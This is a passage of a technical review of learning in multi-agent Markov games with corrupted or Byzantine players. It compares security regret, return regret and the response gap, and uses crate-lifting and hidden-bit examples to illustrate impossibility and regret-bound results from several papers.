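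Small differences in the results may also be due to chance. With 250 episodes, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about three percentage points, before allowing for differences between training runs. That error is as large as RAP's lead over BATPAL against DYN-2 in 2s3z.

A high score also doesn't show that a trained policy is an equilibrium. To check for a worst-case equilibrium, a researcher would have to retrain each honest agent alone, with the other honest agents' policies fixed, and see whether it can improve its worst case. Testing each possible improvement requires another search for the most harmful attack, and an error in that search can make a policy look like an equilibrium when it isn't. In a small game with a fixed team policy, the researcher can calculate the most harmful attack exactly instead of training an attacker, because the attacker is then the only decision-maker.

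### The missing comparison

The studies described here change the task, the training method and the attack together, so we can't tell from them whether a wrong prior, a wrong bound $k$ or a wrong assumption about the attacker's objective does the most damage. None of them tests each error separately on the same benchmark. In the crate game, the damage does depend on which assumption is wrong. A team that plays SSS still gets at least 5 if it is wrong about the attacker's objective, but it can get 0 if it is wrong about the bound.

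A fair test would give a Bayesian team, a worst-case team and an ordinary team the same base algorithm and amount of tuning. It would report each team's reward without an attack, its average reward under each wrong assumption, and its reward when the attacker chooses the most damaging victim. The matrix game that Li and colleagues used would be a good starting point because it is small enough to check the learned attackers against exact calculations. But it has only two agents, so testing a wrong value of $k$ would require a slightly larger game.

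## Whether the attacker can be learned during play

A team wouldn't need a prior or a bound $k$ for long if it could learn during play who is corrupted and what they do. The example of the client with two advisers is encouraging because one piece of bad advice exposes the corrupted adviser.

But a corrupted adviser reveals nothing while it gives good advice. Suppose the first 99 rounds are worth 10 each and the last is worth 1,000. If adviser 1 is corrupted but gives bad advice only in the last round, the client loses the 1,000, and the 99 rounds of good advice may only have made the client trust adviser 1 more.

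Theorists who study learning against an attacker usually assume that every round has the same stakes and ask how the learner's losses grow over many rounds. That growth depends on which losses they count.

### Rewards lost and guarantees missed

Regret is the difference between what a benchmark would have earned over $K$ episodes and what the learner earned. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. For instance, a regret of $\sqrt{K}$ is 100 after 10,000 episodes (0.01 per episode) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per episode).

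One possible benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. Always playing paper would win half the games and tie the rest, while the equilibrium policy, which picks moves at random, breaks even on average. A learner with low regret against this benchmark has to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

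The other common benchmark is a guaranteed value, which doesn't depend on what the opponent happens to do. Sun and Wang use the security value $v^*$ of their Byzantine team decision process. Let $\pi_k$ be the team's policy in episode $k$, $W(\pi_k)$ its worst-case value, and $m_k$ its expected reward given how the attacker actually responds in that episode. Sun and Wang then define:

- the *security regret*, $\sum_k (v^* - W(\pi_k))$, which measures how far the team's guarantees fall short of the best possible guarantee;
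- the *return regret*, $\sum_k (v^* - m_k)$, which measures how far its expected rewards fall short;
- the *response gap*, $D_K = \sum_k (m_k - W(\pi_k))$, which measures how much milder the attacker was than it could have been.

For each episode, adding and subtracting $m_k$ gives

$$v^* - W(\pi_k) = (v^* - m_k) + (m_k - W(\pi_k))$$

and summing over episodes shows that security regret equals return regret plus the response gap. The response gap is never negative, because the attacker's actual response is one of the responses over which $W$ takes the minimum. Return regret can be negative, since a mild attacker may let the team earn more than $v^*$.

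In the crate game with an insider, $v^* = 5$. One episode can contribute the following amounts:

| Team's plan | Corrupted robot picks | Return regret | Response gap | Security regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSS | S | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| RRR | S | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| RRR | R | −5 | 10 | 5 |

In the last row, the team earns 10, twice the security value, and sees no sign of a problem. Its security regret is still 5, because the corrupted robot could have made the team drop the crate.

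### A hidden bit

One might expect the team to be safe once it knows which player is corrupted. Sun and Wang prove that it may not be, with a game that has two players and one step. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Player 2 is corrupted, and player 1 knows it. What player 1 doesn't know is a bit $\theta$, either 0 or 1, which stays the same in every episode and determines the reward:

| | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 |
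|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays $\theta$ | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays the other number | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 could guarantee a reward of 1 by always playing $\theta$, so $v^* = 1$. If it plays $\theta$ with probability $p$, its worst-case value is $p$, and its security regret for that episode is $1 - p$.

Suppose the attacker plays 0 in every episode. The reward is then always 1, whatever player 1 does and whatever $\theta$ is. The proof takes three steps:

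1. Player 1 observes exactly the same thing whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Any learning algorithm, even a randomised one, therefore plays 0 with the same probability $q_k$ in both cases.
2. In episode $k$, its security regret is $1 - q_k$ if $\theta = 0$ and $q_k$ if $\theta = 1$.
3. These add up to 1 in each episode and to $K$ over all episodes. For at least one value of $\theta$, the expected security regret is therefore at least $K/2$.

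Return regret is zero in both cases, so all the security regret comes from the response gap. Tossing a coin in each episode gives an expected security regret of $K/2$ for either value of $\theta$. Always playing 0 gives zero if $\theta = 0$ and $K$ if $\theta = 1$. Neither longer observation nor more computing power helps. Knowing that the attacker is hostile wouldn't help either, because player 1 still wouldn't know which of its own actions protects it.

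How much this matters depends on how bad a single failure would be. Player 1 can play 0 until it gets a reward of 0, then play 1 from then on. It loses nothing if $\theta = 0$, and if $\theta = 1$ it loses one point the first time player 2 plays 1 and nothing after that. Its total loss is therefore at most one point, even though its security regret can be as high as $K$. For a team that can tolerate one dropped crate, return regret is the sensible measure, and the impossibility theorem matters little. The theorem matters more if one failure would be a disaster, or if the designer plans to stop the learning after $K$ episodes and use the final policy for something important, as when robots practise with empty crates before lifting a full one.

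Sun and Wang also caution that the theorem does not mean nobody can learn to be secure against a powerful attacker. An attacker is in this sense easiest to learn from when it chooses the most harmful response to the team's policy in every episode, because the response gap is then zero and security regret equals return regret, which a learner can keep low.

### Learning what a plan guarantees

For the positive result, let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions the team can plan. Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose expected security regret is at most of order

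$$H^2 S \sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term bounds the return regret, and it holds however the attacker behaves, as long as the corrupted set stays the same in every episode. The second term is the expected response gap, which the hidden-bit game shows to be unavoidable.

The algorithm works with a large collection of candidate guarantees. Each candidate recommends a plan in every state and claims that, under this plan, the reward plus the value of the next state will average at least some amount $c$. It claims nothing about other plans. In each episode, the learner:

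1. predicts what would happen under each policy;
2. rules out candidates whose claims have conflicted too much with its predictions so far;
3. draws a policy at random, with probabilities that balance earning what the remaining candidates promise against gathering evidence that could rule them out;
4. observes the states and rewards and revises its predictions.

Sun and Wang adapt this method from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). The predictions come from an imaginary betting market in which each candidate has its own bettor. If a candidate is true and the market's predictions contradict it, its bettor makes money on average. The market sets its predictions to keep the bettors' total wealth constant. No bettor can therefore profit indefinitely, which limits how much the predictions can contradict a true candidate. Sun and Wang's main change is to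 make each candidate use one set of next-state values for all states at a given step, which reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

The learner never identifies the corrupted players because it doesn't need to. In the crate game, "planning SSS earns at least 5" is true whichever robot the attacker controls. In the example with two advisers, one piece of bad advice from adviser 1 refutes the claim that following adviser 1 always earns 10, but not the same claim about adviser 2. The client can then follow adviser 2 without knowing why adviser 1's advice was bad.

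The benchmark $v^*$ is 10 for this client, so low return regret means that its average reward over many rounds approaches 10 or more, compared with the 6 it can guarantee in a single round.

Computation limits the result's practical use. Choosing the probabilities in step 3 requires solving an optimisation problem over every remaining candidate and every possible policy. Sun and Wang assume a *decision oracle* that solves it to within $1/K^2$, and neither they nor Appel and Kosoy provide an algorithm that does so in polynomial time. The number of joint plans also grows exponentially with team size, so ten robots with four actions each have over a million joint plans.

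The bound also has large constants. The crate game has one step, one state and eight joint plans. With payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, return regret can't exceed $K$ under any policy, but Sun and Wang's explicit bound falls below $K$ only after about 11 million episodes. A learner may do far better than the bound. For a team of this size, the theorem describes how regret grows in the long run, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of regret over a few thousand lifts.

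### Opponents who hide their actions

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, a related paper on two-player games, points out that a learner who can't see its opponent's actions can't learn the game's transition probabilities, even from infinitely many episodes. The learner sees which state the game moved to, but can't tell which opposing action led to it.

Under these conditions, competing with the best policy in hindsight can take exponentially long. The paper's proof uses a game like a combination lock. The learner gets a reward only at the end of an episode, and only if it has entered every bit of an $H$-bit code correctly. The opponent scrambles the states along the way so that the learner gets no hints from them. The learner can do little better than try one code after another, and with 30 steps there are more than a billion codes. Regret therefore grows in proportion to $K$ until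 $K$ is of order $2^H$.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* proves a similar exponential bound even for a learner who sees the opponent's every action but not the policy behind it. An opponent with a fixed policy can base its actions on the whole history of an episode, which lets it imitate an environment with hidden parts. If the opponent reveals its policy after every episode, a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against the best Markov policy in hindsight, although the computation remains hard. A real attacker is unlikely to reveal its policy, but an investigator might learn it by recovering the software of a compromised robot.

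*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* avoids the exponential bound by using the game's minimax value as the benchmark. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a regret bound of order $K^{2/3}$ that doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. It also works with many players whose payoffs the learner doesn't know, because the learner can treat all the others as one opponent. But the learner then competes only with the value it could guarantee if everyone else worked against it. In the crate game, that value is 3.33 for player 1, while SSS guarantees 5.

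The exponent of 2/3 comes partly from attackers who behave well at first, as *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Suppose an opponent does no harm for 990,000 episodes, then takes one point from the learner in each of the next 10,000. A learner that estimates the harm by averaging over all past episodes still estimates only 0.01 points per episode at the end. Its estimates for the last 10,000 episodes add up to at most 100 points, but it loses 10,000. Giving recent episodes more weight would let it react sooner, but its estimates would be noisier because they would rest on fewer observations.

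*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) uses a stricter benchmark, the value the learner could have guaranteed if the opponent were limited to the behaviours it actually used, combined freely across states. For example, if a corrupted robot only ever picks R, the benchmark for the other two is 10, instead of the 5.45 they could guarantee against a blind attacker. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret against this benchmark equals regret against the best policy in hindsight. The paper's algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ against such an opponent and $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case.

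Liu and colleagues reduce the worst-case regret to order $\sqrt{K}$ under the same benchmark. Over a million episodes, that lowers it from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants. Their learner keeps many candidate predictions of future losses. It judges each candidate by its record over whole episodes, then adjusts the weights state by state so that the predictions stay consistent with the losses of the policy it plays. However, there can be as many as $(HK+1)^S$ candidates. With five steps, ten states and 1,000 episodes, that is about $10^{37}$, so nobody could run the algorithm as written.

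These are the assumptions behind the regret bounds, which omit constants and logarithmic factors:

| Source | What the opponent may do | Benchmark | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* | Use any Markov policy, and change it between episodes | Minimax value | $H^2 S^{1/3} A^{1/3} K^{2/3}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | The same, after seeing the learner's policy but not its current action | Guaranteed value against the behaviours used | $H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}$ |
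| Appel and Kosoy | Anything a true model allows, depending on the full history | Guaranteed value under that model | $H \sqrt{S^3 A K}$ |
| Sun and Wang | Overwrite a fixed set of players' actions, depending on the full history and the current plan | Security value | $H^2 S \sqrt{AK}$ (return regret) |

(The bounds aren't directly comparable in $H$ and $S$. Liu and colleagues count the states at all steps together, and Appel and Kosoy scale rewards differently.)

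To compare the results for an insider, Sun and Wang split each step in two, so that the team moves first and the attacker second. If the attacker uses a Markov policy within each episode, the bound from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* then becomes a bound on return regret, still of order $K^{2/3}$. The bounds in the table limit security regret only if the response gap is also small.

### How low regret can leave a team exposed

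Appel and Kosoy's framework also shows how learning can make a team less secure. In each of their models, nature chooses the outcome probabilities from a set, as in a robust Markov decision process. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict how objects will move but can predict only the range of things people might do.

Several models can be true at once. If the corrupted robot in the crate game has always followed the plan, then "planning RRR earns at least 10" and "planning SSS earns at least 5" are both true so far. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret under every model will earn at least about as much as the most optimistic true model guarantees. If the robot keeps following the plan, such a learner will eventually earn close to 10, which it can do only by planning RRR almost every time.

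Measured by return regret, this is a success. Without any prior over the attacker's aims, the team has learned that the attacker is harmless and has dropped protection it doesn't need. But the team's security regret grows by 5 in each episode that it plans RRR. An attacker can therefore get the team to adopt a fragile policy by cooperating until the team switches to it.

This strategy does little for an attacker who wants to minimise the team's total reward over all $K$ episodes. Sun and Wang's bound on return regret covers attackers who hold back, so the team's average reward is still close to $v^*$ or higher. Waiting does let the attacker choose when to strike, which helps if some episodes matter more than others or if the attacker can wait until the learning has stopped.

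### When beliefs converge to the truth

Li and colleagues argue that beliefs about who is corrupted converge to the truth. Their result relies on different assumptions from the impossibility theorem about what the learner knows and how the attacker behaves, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

In the hidden-bit game, suppose player 1 starts with a 50 percent belief that $\theta = 1$ and knows that the attacker always plays 0. The reward is then certain to be 1 under either value of $\theta$, so observing it provides no evidence about $\theta$, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 50 percent forever.

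A wrong assumption about the attacker can be worse than no convergence at all. Assuming the worst is a cautious way to choose a policy, but it can mislead a player who uses it to interpret good results. Suppose player 1 believes that the attacker always does as much harm as possible and therefore always plays 1. Player 1 plays 0 and gets a reward of 1. It concludes that $\theta = 0$, since under its assumption the reward would otherwise have been 0. If $\theta$ is actually 1 and the attacker is only pretending to be harmless, player 1 is certain of something false after one episode. It then keeps playing 0, the only action that leaves it exposed.

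Li and colleagues' agents also start with more knowledge than Sun and Wang's learner. They train in a simulator against attackers who try to do harm, so they can learn before deployment what each kind of attack does to the team. At deployment, the agents mainly lack knowledge of who is corrupted. Sun and Wang's learner has no such training and has to learn what an attack could do from the attacker's behaviour.

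The timing of the learning also affects whether the attacker has a reason to hide. Li and colleagues' agents update their beliefs within an episode, so an attacker who minimises the reward for the whole episode may benefit from hiding at first. In Sun and Wang's setting, the team commits to a Markov policy for each episode and learns only between episodes, so an attacker who cares about one episode at a time gains nothing by hiding. Its worst response keeps the response gap at zero. A patient attacker may hold back for many episodes, and the gap then grows. Both approaches also need the corrupted set to stay the same, within an episode for Li and colleagues and across all $K$ episodes for Sun and Wang.

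A designer can sometimes supply the missing evidence by staging an attack. In the hidden-bit game, the designer can learn $\theta$ from a single test by making player 2 play 1, because the reward then shows whether player 1's action was right. The designer must control player 2 before the attacker takes over, and a larger game may have far too many combinations of states and actions to test them all. The team's guarantee then depends on whether the tests included the action that the attacker is saving for later.
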